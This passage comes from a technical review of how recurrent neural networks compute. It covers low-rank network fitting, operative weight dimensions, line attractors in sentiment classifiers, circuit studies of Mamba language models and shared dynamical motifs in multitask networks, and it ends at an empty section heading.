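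Ordinary training does not produce a low-rank weight matrix. *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022) therefore fits a low-rank network to the activity of an ordinary one, using a method called LINT (Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories). Each unit in the new network corresponds to one unit in the original. An optimiser adjusts m, n and the input vectors to minimise the squared difference between the two networks' firing rates, summed over units, times and trial types. The analyst starts with rank one and raises the rank until the fit stops improving.

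Valente and colleagues first tested the method on 512-unit networks that were low-rank to begin with. For the context-dependent task, the original and recovered weights had a correlation of only 0.57, even though the activity matched well. In the Gaussian theory, only the overlaps of n with m and the input vectors matter, so the researchers removed the rest of n from both networks, and the remaining "effective" weights had a correlation of 0.99. For a task that required comparing two successive stimuli, the effective weights had a correlation of only 0.63, although the fitted network explained 98% of the variance in activity.

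Removing part of n is an approximation in a finite network. In the four-unit example, keeping only the component of n along m leaves the overlap at 2 but moves the stable states from ±1.376 to about ±1.10.

Valente and colleagues then applied LINT to networks trained without any restriction on rank. A rank-one network was enough to reproduce the activity for the context-dependent task, and a rank-two network for the comparison task. They also tried reducing the original weight matrix directly, by writing it as a sum of rank-one products and keeping only the largest. For the context-dependent task, matching the rank-one network's fit required four or five products, and many more with some other training settings. The largest parts of a weight matrix are evidently not always the ones that matter for the task.

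The fitted rank-one network contained two populations with strong weights from the context cues, which shifted the populations' gains in opposite ways. Silencing either population in the fitted network impaired performance in one context but not the other. Valente and colleagues saw the same pattern when they silenced the corresponding units in the original network. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the fit used only the intact network's activity. The two populations did not stand out in the original weights, so an analyst who looked only at those weights would probably have missed them.

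A rank-one network also explained 66% and 57% of the variance in the 2013 recordings from the two monkeys, on trial types held out from fitting. Silencing most of the model's units had little effect on its performance, but nobody tested this by silencing the corresponding neurons in the monkeys.

Many weight matrices can reproduce the same recorded activity, so *JEDI* (2026), which generates network weights from recordings, includes a penalty that favours low rank. The penalty makes the weights easier to interpret, but the preference for low rank is an assumption. The required rank also depends on the task. When Valente and colleagues trained networks to recall the K-th most recent stimulus in a series, the rank that LINT needed grew with K.

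### How much of the weight matrix a task needs

Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, measure the importance of a part of the weight matrix by what happens to the dynamics without it. For a direction a of length 1, they replace W with

W − a(aᵀW)

which removes all recurrent input along a. They then compare the next state of the changed network with that of the original. The operative dimensions at a given hidden state are the directions whose removal changes the next state most. The researchers collect them from more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories and use PCA to combine them into one ordered list. A similar procedure gives directions for the rows of W, which concern the activity that the weights read instead of the input they produce.

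Krause and colleagues trained 20 networks of 100 units on each of two tasks, then rebuilt the weight matrices from a limited number of dimensions:

| Task | Largest ordinary dimensions needed | Operative column dimensions needed | Operative row dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| Generating sine waves | 86 of 100 | 29 of 100 | 41 of 100 |

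The ordinary dimensions are those that account for most of the variance in the weights, and they were counted in one example network per task. Krause and colleagues set a generous threshold for adequate performance, accepting an error up to four times that of the full network.

Adding ordinary dimensions did not steadily improve performance. One network made the right choices with 60 dimensions, but with 61 it sent trials for both choices to the same endpoint. The 61st dimension changed the dynamics only slightly, but it did so near the start of the trial, when a small push determines which way the state goes.

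Low-dimensional activity can explain why there are so few operative column dimensions. Removing a direction a from the column space of W changes the next state by an amount proportional to |aᵀWr|, where r is the vector of firing rates. This change is largest when a points along Wr, the recurrent input at that moment, so the operative column dimensions are the main directions of the recurrent input during the task. If the firing rates vary in only a few dimensions, so does this input, and most of W acts on patterns of activity that hardly occur. Krause and colleagues likewise derive a close link between the number of operative dimensions and the dimensionality of the activity. Networks that had to produce up to five sine waves at once needed more operative dimensions and higher-dimensional activity.

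The method still helps to locate a computation in the weights. Operative dimensions from the two contexts were only weakly aligned, and a network rebuilt from one context's dimensions performed poorly in the other. A network rebuilt from the dimensions for one choice performed comparatively well on trials with the other choice. These results agree with Mante and colleagues' finding of a separate line attractor for each context.

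Because the dimensions come from states visited during the task, they may leave out weights that the network needs under other conditions. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports an example in networks trained by reinforcement learning to keep track of a location. A low-rank core produced the main pattern of activity, but the networks also needed higher-rank connectivity to localise accurately and remain robust to unfamiliar input statistics. An analyst who discards the smaller parts of a weight matrix should therefore test precision and performance on unfamiliar inputs, as well as average performance on the training task.

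### Structure that appears only in learning

Some features of the weights have no effect on what a network does now but affect how it will change with further training. Ger and Barak identify these features in rank-one networks. If the units are linear, the overlaps of n with m, n with I, w with m, and w with I determine κ and the output. Ger and Barak call these four overlaps loss-visible because the training error depends only on them. Six other quantities are loss-invisible: the squared lengths of the four vectors, the overlap of m with I, and the overlap of n with w.

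Gradient descent does not adjust an overlap directly. It changes n in proportion to m, and m in proportion to n. The immediate effect of a training step on the overlap σ is therefore

Δσ = −(η/N)(|m|² + |n|²) ∂L/∂σ

plus terms from the other overlaps. Here η is the learning rate, L is the training error, and |m|² is the average squared entry of m. Suppose that |m|² and |n|² are both 1, and that someone adds to m a component perpendicular to n and w that raises |m|² to 4. All four visible overlaps stay the same, so the output does too. The sum in brackets rises from 2 to 5, so the same error now changes σ two and a half times as fast.

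Ger and Barak built two linear networks with the same visible overlaps but different invisible ones. The networks' outputs were indistinguishable, even with noise added to the input. Once training on a new task began, the outputs diverged, and only one network's error plateaued.

In nonlinear networks, the lengths of m and I and their overlap affect the gain and so become visible. The remaining invisible quantities can reflect earlier training. Ger and Barak simulated 20 networks that each learned one of two tasks and then the same third task. After adding a little noise to the overlaps, they could still identify a network's first task from the invisible ones, while the visible ones gave only chance accuracy.

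An analyst can ignore the invisible overlaps when explaining a network's current behaviour, but not when predicting how retraining will change it. Two networks that pass every behavioural test may respond differently to the same additional training. The theory covers rank-one networks in which training adjusts the vectors themselves, whereas ordinary training adjusts the full matrix W.

### Adding up paths through the network

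LINT and operative dimensions both require records of the network's activity. Researchers have read some weights directly, including convolutional ones in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, but in most recurrent networks an input reaches the output through many connections over several steps. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation in Neural Networks*, therefore add up whole paths. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it. If W contains all the input, recurrent and output weights, the entries of its power Wᵏ give the total strength of all paths with k connections. Their measure, a truncated form of what graph theorists call the resolvent, is

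R = Σ (α W/λ)ᵏ, summed from k = 2 to L + 1

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of W, α is 0.8, and L is the number of time steps. The part of R that runs from inputs to outputs gives a single map of influence.

Sharma and colleagues trained ten networks on each of four tasks, with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units, 16 outputs and five time steps. The inputs were noisy features in four groups, and the networks had to output the group averages or combinations of them. The researchers then compared the path sums and the recurrent weights with the mathematically optimal map from inputs to outputs:

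| Task | Correlation of path sums with optimal map | Correlation of recurrent weights with optimal map |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Subtraction | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The comparison puts the recurrent weights at some disadvantage because the hidden units are numbered arbitrarily. Hidden unit 3 has no particular connection with input 3 or output 3, and renumbering the hidden units would rearrange the recurrent matrix without changing what the network does. Renumbering would not change the path sums, because they include the input and output weights. The low correlations therefore show that the recurrent matrix is hard to interpret alone, but it may still contain the relevant structure.

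The length of a path also indicates when its input arrived. An input at the last time step can reach the output only through two connections, and each earlier step adds one more. For example, suppose two hidden units swap their values at every step, and the first unit receives input 1 and feeds output 1. The recurrent weights connect each unit only to the other, but a signal that enters through input 1 two steps before the end returns to the first unit and reaches output 1. In a test that alternated informative signals with pure noise, Sharma and colleagues found the expected groups in paths of two, four and six connections, which carried the signals, and only weak traces of them in paths of three and five.

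Path sums ignore the units' changing gains, so they describe the routes a signal could take but not how strongly each route transmits it in a given state. In the two-population example, each path from the motion and colour inputs to the output has the same path strength in both contexts because the weights do not change. The path sums would show that both inputs can reach the output, but not that the cue determines which one controls the choice.

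## Networks that process text (2015 to 2026)

The designer of a flip-flop task knows in advance that the network has to store bits, but nobody can list which variables a network will store when it processes ordinary text, which has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Early studies therefore examined the units one at a time, looking for any whose activity had an obvious meaning.

### Units with a readable meaning

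Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. The networks read one character at a time and predicted the next. Each memory cell in an LSTM follows the rule

c(t) = f c(t−1) + i g

In an LSTM, the forget gate sets how much of its old value a cell keeps, and the input gate sets how much of a new value it adds. Karpathy and colleagues coloured the text according to the value of a single cell, and for some cells the pattern was obvious. One cell started high after each line break and declined with every character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose with the code's indentation.

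One quotation cell worked across about 230 characters, although training sent error signals back through only 100. The cell may have simply retained its value, in which case its forget gate would have to average about 0.997 to keep half of the value over 230 characters. At 0.9, the level above which Karpathy and colleagues classed a gate as saturated, less than a billionth would remain. Alternatively, feedback through other units could have kept renewing the value, as the one-unit memory renews its own. The coloured text would look the same either way, so one would have to trace the weights into the cell to tell which mechanism it used.

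It is also unclear whether the network uses the cell. The LSTM predicted closing braces in the Linux code better than a model that saw only the previous 20 characters, and its advantage grew with the distance to the matching brace, up to about 60 characters. The network as a whole therefore keeps long-range information, but Karpathy and colleagues did not silence any cells to see whether the predictions got worse. The visualisation tool *LSTMVis* (2016) has the same limitation. It showed that the hidden state of a network trained on parentheses nested up to four levels deep changed mostly at the parentheses, which suggests, but does not establish, that the network counts the nesting level.

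Most units have no such clear meaning, and the readable ones may not be the most important.

### A line attractor for sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, analysed the whole hidden state instead. They trained networks to classify Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. They compared the LSTM, the GRU, the update gate RNN (a simpler gated network) and the simple RNN, which has no gates. Their baseline was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and adds up a fixed weight for each word.

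| Test accuracy | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Simple RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On IMDB the bag-of-words model beat every recurrent network tested, and on Yelp the best network beat it by only about 2.5 percentage points. Adding up word values is evidently enough to classify most reviews, so one might expect the networks to do something similar.

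Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for slow points with the input set to zero. Zero is a reasonable stand-in for an uninformative word because the average word vector is very close to zero. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, they found about 500 slow points, which lay along a nearly one-dimensional curve. The curve ran in the direction of the readout weights, so the state's position along it largely determined the network's prediction.

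The eigenvalues at these points show how long the network can store evidence. In discrete time, the time constant for an eigenvalue λ is

τ = 1/|ln |λ||

The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, where a token is roughly a word. The next two had time constants of about 100 tokens, and the rest had shorter ones. An average Yelp review in the dataset has about 175 words. By the end of such a review, the slowest direction retains 84% of what the first word contributed, while a direction with a time constant of 100 tokens retains 17%.

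The effect of a single word then follows from the linear system. If x is the vector that represents the word and J_inp contains the derivatives of the update with respect to the input, the word initially displaces the state by J_inp x. After k more steps, the displacement is

Σ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · J_inp x), summed over the eigenvalues

Here rₐ and ℓₐ are the right and left eigenvectors for eigenvalue λₐ. The left eigenvector for the slowest direction, ℓ₁, has the same role as the selection vector in the work of Mante and colleagues. The dot product ℓ₁ · J_inp x measures the word's lasting effect, and r₁ is the direction in which the state moves.

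Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed this number for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, chosen by their weights in a bag-of-words model. All along the curve, it was near zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative words. The vector r₁ pointed along the curve, so positive and negative words moved the state in opposite directions along the line attractor. The same arrangement appeared in nearly all combinations of architecture and dataset, though the simple RNN trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

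To test the linear approximation, the researchers computed the next state at each word with both the LSTM and the linear system at the nearest fixed point. The results differed by around 10% of the length of the state vector. This is a lenient measure, because a single word may change the state by only a small fraction of its length. The line attractor explains how the network accumulates evidence, but the linear approximation cannot replace the network. When it ran through a whole review on its own, errors built up and it classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so linear dynamics can be nearly sufficient for the task.

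### A review, word by word

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) used an artificial language to study modifiers. "Awesome" has a value of +2, "good" +1, "bad" −1 and neutral words 0, and these values can be treated as movements of the state along the line. "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the values of the next four.

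| Word | Effect | Position without modifiers | Position with modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| food | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| but | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| not | reverses the next four | 2 | 2 |
| good | +1 | 3 | 1 |
| service | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| and | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| extremely | doubles the next | 3 | 1 |
| bad | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| coffee | 0 | 2 | −1 |

A network that only moved its state along a line by a fixed amount for each word would end at +2 and wrongly classify the review as positive. Accounting for the modifiers gives −1.

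The trained gated networks use word order. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews, the GRU's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, close to the accuracy of the bag-of-words model. Shuffling made little difference to the simple RNN, which had apparently not learned to use context.

### How "not" changes the next word

In the GRU, a modifier pushes the hidden state off the line attractor, into a region where the next word moves the state by a different amount than usual or in the opposite direction. The modifier's influence fades as the state relaxes back to the line.

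One extra variable m, the state's distance from the line in some direction, is enough to illustrate this. In this illustration, a word that normally moves the state by v moves it by v(1 + m), where m is 0 on the line. In the artificial language, "extremely" sets m to 1, so "good" counts as +2, and "not" sets m to −2, so "good" counts as −1.

To find modifiers in real reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took the 10,000 most common words and compared J_inp at a point on the line with J_inp just after each word. A large difference means the word has changed how the network will respond to the next one. The largest changes came from expected words such as "not", "never" and "definitely", but also from "zero", "two" and "poisoning". "Zero" makes sense as a modifier because reviewers write "zero stars".

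Two directions perpendicular to the line accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the states that followed modifiers. Words like "not" lay on the opposite side of this plane from words like "extremely". The effects decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. Four tokens after a modifier, about 21% of the displacement remains in the first direction and 39% in the second, so the real network lacks the sharp cutoff of the four-word rule in the table. A plot of the first two principal components would not show this mechanism, because these brief excursions lie mostly outside them.

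To test whether the network needs these directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took a GRU trained on the artificial language, linearised it around the line attractor, and deleted the part of its post-modifier state that projected onto a chosen left eigenvector. Deleting one very fast mode eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad", and deleting one pair of oscillating modes eliminated the effect of "not", even with neutral words in between.

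Removing a three-dimensional modifier subspace from the hidden state at every step left the Yelp-trained network unable to distinguish "awesome" from "not awesome" or "extremely awesome", but it still accumulated the values of individual words. Its test accuracy fell about as much as it did when the words were shuffled. Removing three random dimensions instead had almost no effect. This is causal evidence that the network uses the modifier subspace to process context, and that this processing is largely separable from the accumulation of word values.

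The hidden state also starts each review away from the line, in a position that makes the first words count more, much as the word "extremely" would. Removing this displacement lowered accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points, or 68 test reviews. The last words also count more, because each word's initial effect on the readout is larger than its lasting effect and takes around 50 tokens to settle. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of every review, which lets the last words' effects settle, reduced the number of correct answers by 20, so both effects contribute little to performance.

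### Rebuilding the classifier

If this account is correct, a bag-of-words model with decaying modifiers should perform about as well as the GRU. Near the line, the change in J_inp is approximately

ΔJ_inp = Σ (m_p · δ) A_p, summed over p

where δ is the displacement from the line, each m_p is a modifier direction, and each A_p is a fixed matrix that gives the resulting change in the effects of words. One term captured 83% of the variation in J_inp across modifiers, two captured 96%, and three 98%. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built the corresponding features into the bag-of-words model and trained it on Yelp:

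| Model | Test accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% |
| With modifiers that scale each word's usual weight | 94.76% |
| With separate weights for modified words | 95.40% |
| With extra weights for the beginning and end as well | 95.63% |
| GRU | 95.84% |

The full model recovered about 90% of the GRU's advantage over the bag-of-words baseline. Separate weights help because a modifier doesn't affect all words equally. "Stars", for example, responds strongly to the faster of the two modifier directions and hardly at all to the slower one.

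This test shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient to explain the GRU's accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the GRU's exact computation, because the researchers trained the new model's weights on the reviews instead of taking them from the GRU. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can still disagree on individual reviews.

### How the classes set the dimension

A line is enough for two opposite classes, since the network needs only the difference between the positive and negative evidence. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied tasks with more classes in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and update gate RNNs to classify text by news topic, encyclopedia category, star rating and emotion, and on artificial versions of these tasks.

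The network needs only two dimensions to track evidence for three separate topics. Its final layer, a softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score does not change these probabilities, so evidence of 3 for sport, 1 for business and 2 for politics gives the same result as evidence of 13, 11 and 12. The network can therefore discard the total and keep only the differences. Subtracting the average from either set of scores leaves (1, −1, 0). Scores adjusted this way always sum to zero, so any two determine the third.

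In the trained networks, the slow points filled a roughly equilateral triangle, and the readout vectors for the three classes pointed towards its corners, about 120 degrees apart. Words such as "football" pushed the state towards one corner. With four classes, the triangle became a tetrahedron. In general, N classes produce a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, and experiments with up to ten artificial classes agreed with this.

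Other relationships between the classes gave other shapes:

| Task | What the network tracks | Shape of the slow points | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| N separate topics | relative evidence for each topic | simplex | N − 1 |
| Three or five star ratings | roughly, sentiment and intensity | part of a plane | 2 |
| N labels that can occur together | evidence for each label | square, cube and so on | N |

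Five unrelated classes would require four dimensions, but the order of the star ratings reduced this to two. One dimension was not enough to match the real networks, because in them "horrible" did not count as several repetitions of "poor", and "okay" was evidence for a middling rating instead of having no effect. Labels that can occur together need one dimension each because each label is a separate yes-or-no decision, so the total amount of evidence matters.

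Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from the training data alone. They counted how often each word occurred in each class, then used singular value decomposition to write the table of counts as a sum of rank-one products and see how many products were needed. For star ratings, two products accounted for more than 95% of the variance, matching the plane in the networks.

The attractor's dimension depends on training as well as on the data. A strong penalty on large weights could compress the attractor, and a weak one could expand it. For the emotion task, the match with the artificial data also depended on balancing the number of examples in each class. The attractor's dimension does not describe everything a network does. In the sentiment networks, for example, the directions that handled "not" lay outside the line attractor.

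### Recurrent language models

These classifiers have a few hundred units and perform one narrow task, whereas language models predict the next token of any text, which accumulation alone cannot do. Most large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to pass information directly from earlier tokens to later ones. Several newer families, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, carry a recurrent state instead. Two studies from 2024 tested how well methods developed for transformers work on Mamba.

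Mamba consists of many layers, each with its own recurrent state. A layer splits its input into parallel streams, and within one stream the state vector h follows

h(t) = A(t) ⊙ h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) · h(t) + D x(t)

No nonlinear function acts on h. For a given text, the state is therefore an exact sum of contributions from the earlier tokens. The contribution of token i to the state at time t is

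A(t) ⊙ A(t−1) ⊙ … ⊙ A(i+1) ⊙ B(i) x(i)

In the sentiment LSTM, a sum of this kind was only an approximation and became inaccurate over a whole review. Here an analyst can follow a single token through a layer's state without finding fixed points or linearising anything. Multiplying the token's contribution by C(t) gives its effect on the layer's output at time t, which is comparable to an attention weight.

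No single set of eigenvalues gives the layer's memory span, because A, B and C depend on the current input. Each entry of A(t) has the form exp(−aΔ(t)), where a is a learned positive constant and Δ(t) is a positive number that the layer computes from the input. B(t) is proportional to Δ(t). With a = 1, a token for which Δ is 0.01 leaves 99% of the old state in place and writes little, while a token for which Δ is 3 erases 95% and writes strongly. A stored name would retain about 90% of its strength after ten tokens of the first kind, but less than 5% if one of the ten were of the second kind. How long the layer stores a token therefore depends on every token that follows.

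Searching for attractors doesn't help either, because every entry of A is below 1, so under constant input each layer's state converges to a single fixed point from any starting position. A layer therefore can't hold a bit in one of two stable states, as the one-unit memory does. It has to store information in values that decay slowly, and the analyst has to study how those values change as the network reads the text. The layers also interact nonlinearly. Replacing an activity in one layer can change both what later layers store and the gates that determine how long they store it.

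Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Each prompt introduced three friends and ended partway through a sentence in which two of them gave something to someone. The correct next word was the third friend's name, which the model predicted about 96% of the time.

In their main intervention, they ran the model on one prompt and replaced selected activities with those from a prompt with different names. Replacing the input to layer 0 or layer 39 changed the answer most. They then blocked every layer from passing information about the original names between tokens, and restored layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, which suggests that it mostly processes each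 token in place.

Each layer also has a short convolution, which mixes a token with the three before it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced parts of the convolution separately and found that layer 39 moves information about each name one position forward before storing it, though they don't know why. They could also replace one name with another in the model's answer by changing the activity in layer 39, using averages over many prompts. This suggests that the layer represents names as directions that one can add and subtract, with different directions for the first and second mention of a name.

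Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for the components that recall facts in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan played, then changed the subject to Pelé. In the run with Pelé, they restored one internal state at a time from the run with Jordan and measured how far the probability of "basketball" recovered. Across 400 facts, the effects followed the same pattern as in transformers. They were strong at the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers.

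Sharma and colleagues also changed facts in Mamba by adding a rank-one matrix to the weights of a single layer, so that the layer responds to a particular subject with a different answer, ideally without affecting other subjects. This worked in many early and middle layers, and in any of three weight matrices within a layer. In a transformer, a distinct group of components has strong effects only at the subject's name, but they found no equally clear separation between components in Mamba. A successful edit is limited evidence of where the model stores a fact, since changes in several places can produce the same new answer.

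Both studies located important layers and changed the model's answers in predictable ways, but neither recovered a whole computation as completely as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did for sentiment. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe their circuit as partial. Their automatic search found a sparse set of connections sufficient for the task, but such searches do not identify what each component computes. To match the sentiment work, a researcher would still have to write down the rule by which the state selects the missing name or the fact, and show that a model built from that rule gives the same answers.

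## Networks trained on many tasks at once (2019 to 2026)

Most of the networks described so far performed one task. When a network performs 15 or 20, an analyst also has to find out whether each task has its own mechanism or tasks share parts. Sharing reduces the number of analyses needed, because if every task that involves remembering a direction uses the same memory, the analyst only has to analyze that memory once.

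### Clusters of units

In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. The tasks involved remembering a direction, comparing stimuli, sorting them into categories, and responding towards a stimulus or away from it. Each task had its own rule input, which indicated which task to perform, and training mixed the tasks at random.

Yang and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied between stimuli in each task, to see which tasks the unit takes part in. A unit whose activity is 0.5 for every direction in one task but ranges from 0 to 1 in another carries information about the direction only in the second. They grouped units with similar patterns of variation across tasks and found about 15 clusters in one network. They then lesioned the clusters one at a time, setting their units' outputs to zero, and retested the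 network on all 20 tasks. Units had specialised in processes that several tasks need. One cluster was specialised for the tasks that required a response away from the stimulus, and two others served decisions about the first and second stimulus channels.

The clusters depended on how the researchers built and trained the network. More than 80% of networks with softplus or ReLU units had over five clusters, while about 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh units had only two, the minimum the method allowed. Yang and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also trained networks on one task after another, protecting the weights that earlier tasks relied on. Units in these networks were much more likely to take part in both context-dependent tasks, as were neurons in the 2013 monkey recordings of Mante and colleagues. An animal's brain may therefore share parts between tasks without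 such distinct clusters. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* describes it as unclear whether brains reuse representations across tasks, and investigates this in two monkeys trained to switch between three related tasks.

### A separate system for each period

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, adapted 15 of the tasks and looked for the dynamics behind the clusters. Their main networks follow

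τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W h + B u + b + ξ)

where ξ is noise and σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is the softplus function, a smooth version of the ReLU. The input u has 20 entries. One is a fixation signal, which is 1 while the network must wait and, in most tasks, drops to 0 when it should respond. Four entries give the directions and strengths of two stimuli, and 15 indicate the task. The output gives the response direction φ as cos φ and sin φ, plus a signal that shows whether the network is still waiting.

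A network's fixed points depend on its input, which stays constant within each period of a trial apart from noise. Driscoll and colleagues therefore treat each period as a separate dynamical system. If the motion organised by a set of fixed points carries out a particular computation, they call it a dynamical motif.

### MemoryPro in four periods

In the task MemoryPro, the network sees a direction, remembers it after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in that direction. A network trained only on this task solved it as follows:

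| Period | Fixation input | Stimulus | Relevant fixed points | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 1 | off | one stable point at the centre of a ring | settles at the centre |
| Stimulus | 1 | on | a point that depends on the direction | moves outwards from the centre |
| Memory | 1 | off | the ring around the centre | settles on the ring |
| Response | 0 | off | a ring turned towards the readout | moves to the matching point on the turned ring |

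The context and memory periods have identical inputs and so identical fixed points, but the state starts in a different place. A simple equation for r, the distance from the centre, shows how this can work:

dr/dt = −r(r − 0.5)(r − 1)

The centre (r = 0) and the ring (r = 1) are both stable, and r = 0.5 is the border between them. Before the stimulus, the state stays near the centre. If a stimulus at 60 degrees pushes the state out to r = 0.7, it continues to the ring at 60 degrees and stays there. If the stimulus pushes it only to r = 0.3, it returns to the centre.

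The memory ring lies in directions that don't affect the readout, so the network can store a response without making it. Suppose the ring occupies the first two of four coordinates and the readout uses the last two. A remembered direction of 60 degrees is stored as the state (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0), which gives an output of (0, 0). If the ring tilts by 30 degrees towards the readout, the state becomes (0.43, 0.75, 0.25, 0.43), and the output becomes (0.25, 0.43), which points at 60 degrees.

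### Changing one input into another

Is the response ring the same ring as the one in the memory period? To find out, Driscoll and colleagues gave the network the mixed input

(1 − α) u_memory + α u_response

and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, searching for fixed points at each step. They count a motif as shared if its fixed points move smoothly and keep their stability. A bifurcation on the way counts as evidence of two distinct motifs. In the MemoryPro network, a ring was present at every step and gradually turned towards the readout.

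In the one-unit memory, the upper attractor moves smoothly as the constant input goes from 0 to −0.5, so by this criterion it is the same attractor throughout. If the input goes on to −0.6, the attractor disappears in a bifurcation.

The test gives stronger evidence for sharing than against it. The network was never trained on the intermediate inputs, so nothing in the task required a ring to exist there. If a bifurcation appears, a different path between the same two inputs might have avoided it, and Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check every path.

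The ring may also behave differently in other networks. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) traced the fixed points for MemoryPro in a 15-task network. With the fixation input at 0, the network had a single stable point, and a family of marginally stable points appeared only when the input was near 1. The memory apparently does not survive as a ring during the response in this network.

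### What tasks share

Driscoll and colleagues next trained a network on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, which requires a response in the direction opposite the stimulus. During the stimulus, the network had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. Changing the rule input moved the unstable point, so the same stimulus sent the state to a different stable point in each task. After the stimulus, both tasks used the same ring to store the response direction, which is 60 degrees for both a 60-degree stimulus in MemoryPro and a 240-degree stimulus in MemoryAnti.

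A shortage of units does not explain the sharing, because networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs. In the 15-task networks, the researchers found several kinds:

| Motif | Fixed points | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of a direction | ring attractor | stores any angle |
| Memory of a category | two point attractors | stores which half of the circle a stimulus was in |
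| Decision boundary | unstable point near the border between categories | pushes the state towards one category or the other |
| Delayed response | ring that rotates towards the readout | turns a stored direction into a response |
| Memory of direction and strength | plane attractor | stores a stimulus for comparison with a later one |

Two category tasks shared the same decision boundary and the same two point attractors, although one required a response when two stimuli matched in category and the other when they did not. The researchers found no shared motif in the stimulus periods of DelayAnti, which requires a delayed response away from the stimulus, and ReactPro, which requires an immediate response towards it. The relevant fixed point made a large jump and changed stability between the two rule inputs.

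This also helps explain why Yang and colleagues found few clusters in tanh networks. Motifs that would interfere with one another need perpendicular patterns of activity. Two tanh units can produce the perpendicular patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), each of which uses both units. If activity cannot be negative, two patterns are perpendicular only when no unit is active in both, as in (1, 0) and (0, 1), so different motifs tend to use different units. Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of task periods in tanh networks, but the motifs did not line up with individual units, so a method that clusters units missed them.

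Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, checked the groupings in a 256-unit network with a measure based on responses to disturbances. The product of Jacobians

P(t,s) = J(t−1) J(t−2) … J(s)

gives the effect at time t of a small push at time s. Hazelden compared these effects between tasks and tested how well their similarity identified pairs already known to share a motif, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new measure scored 0.920, slightly below the 0.941 of the simpler variance measure. Shuffling the task labels while keeping the type of period still gave 0.812, so much of the score came from the timing of the periods. The measure does show what training adds for memory. In MemoryPro, the share of the response that spanned long intervals rose from about 0.05% before training to 35%, compared with 1.7%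 in ReactPro, which requires no memory.

### Removing a motif

Yang and colleagues had not explained why lesions harmed some tasks and spared others. Driscoll and colleagues repeated the lesions in a 128-unit network, then searched for fixed points again.

The activity of one cluster varied strongly during delayed responses. Silencing this cluster hardly moved the fixed points in the stimulus periods of MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, and the state still reached about the right place. In the response period, however, the ring barely rotated towards the readout, so the network had encoded the direction but could not output it. Silencing another cluster, specialised for responses away from the stimulus, disrupted MemoryAnti but left the fixed points for MemoryPro almost unchanged.

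These lesions are causal interventions that link a group of units to a particular step of the computation. The clusters match the motifs only approximately. The number of clusters depends on where the analyst cuts a tree of similarities, and the researchers had to lesion two neighbouring clusters together for each of the two memory motifs.

### Reusing motifs to learn a new task

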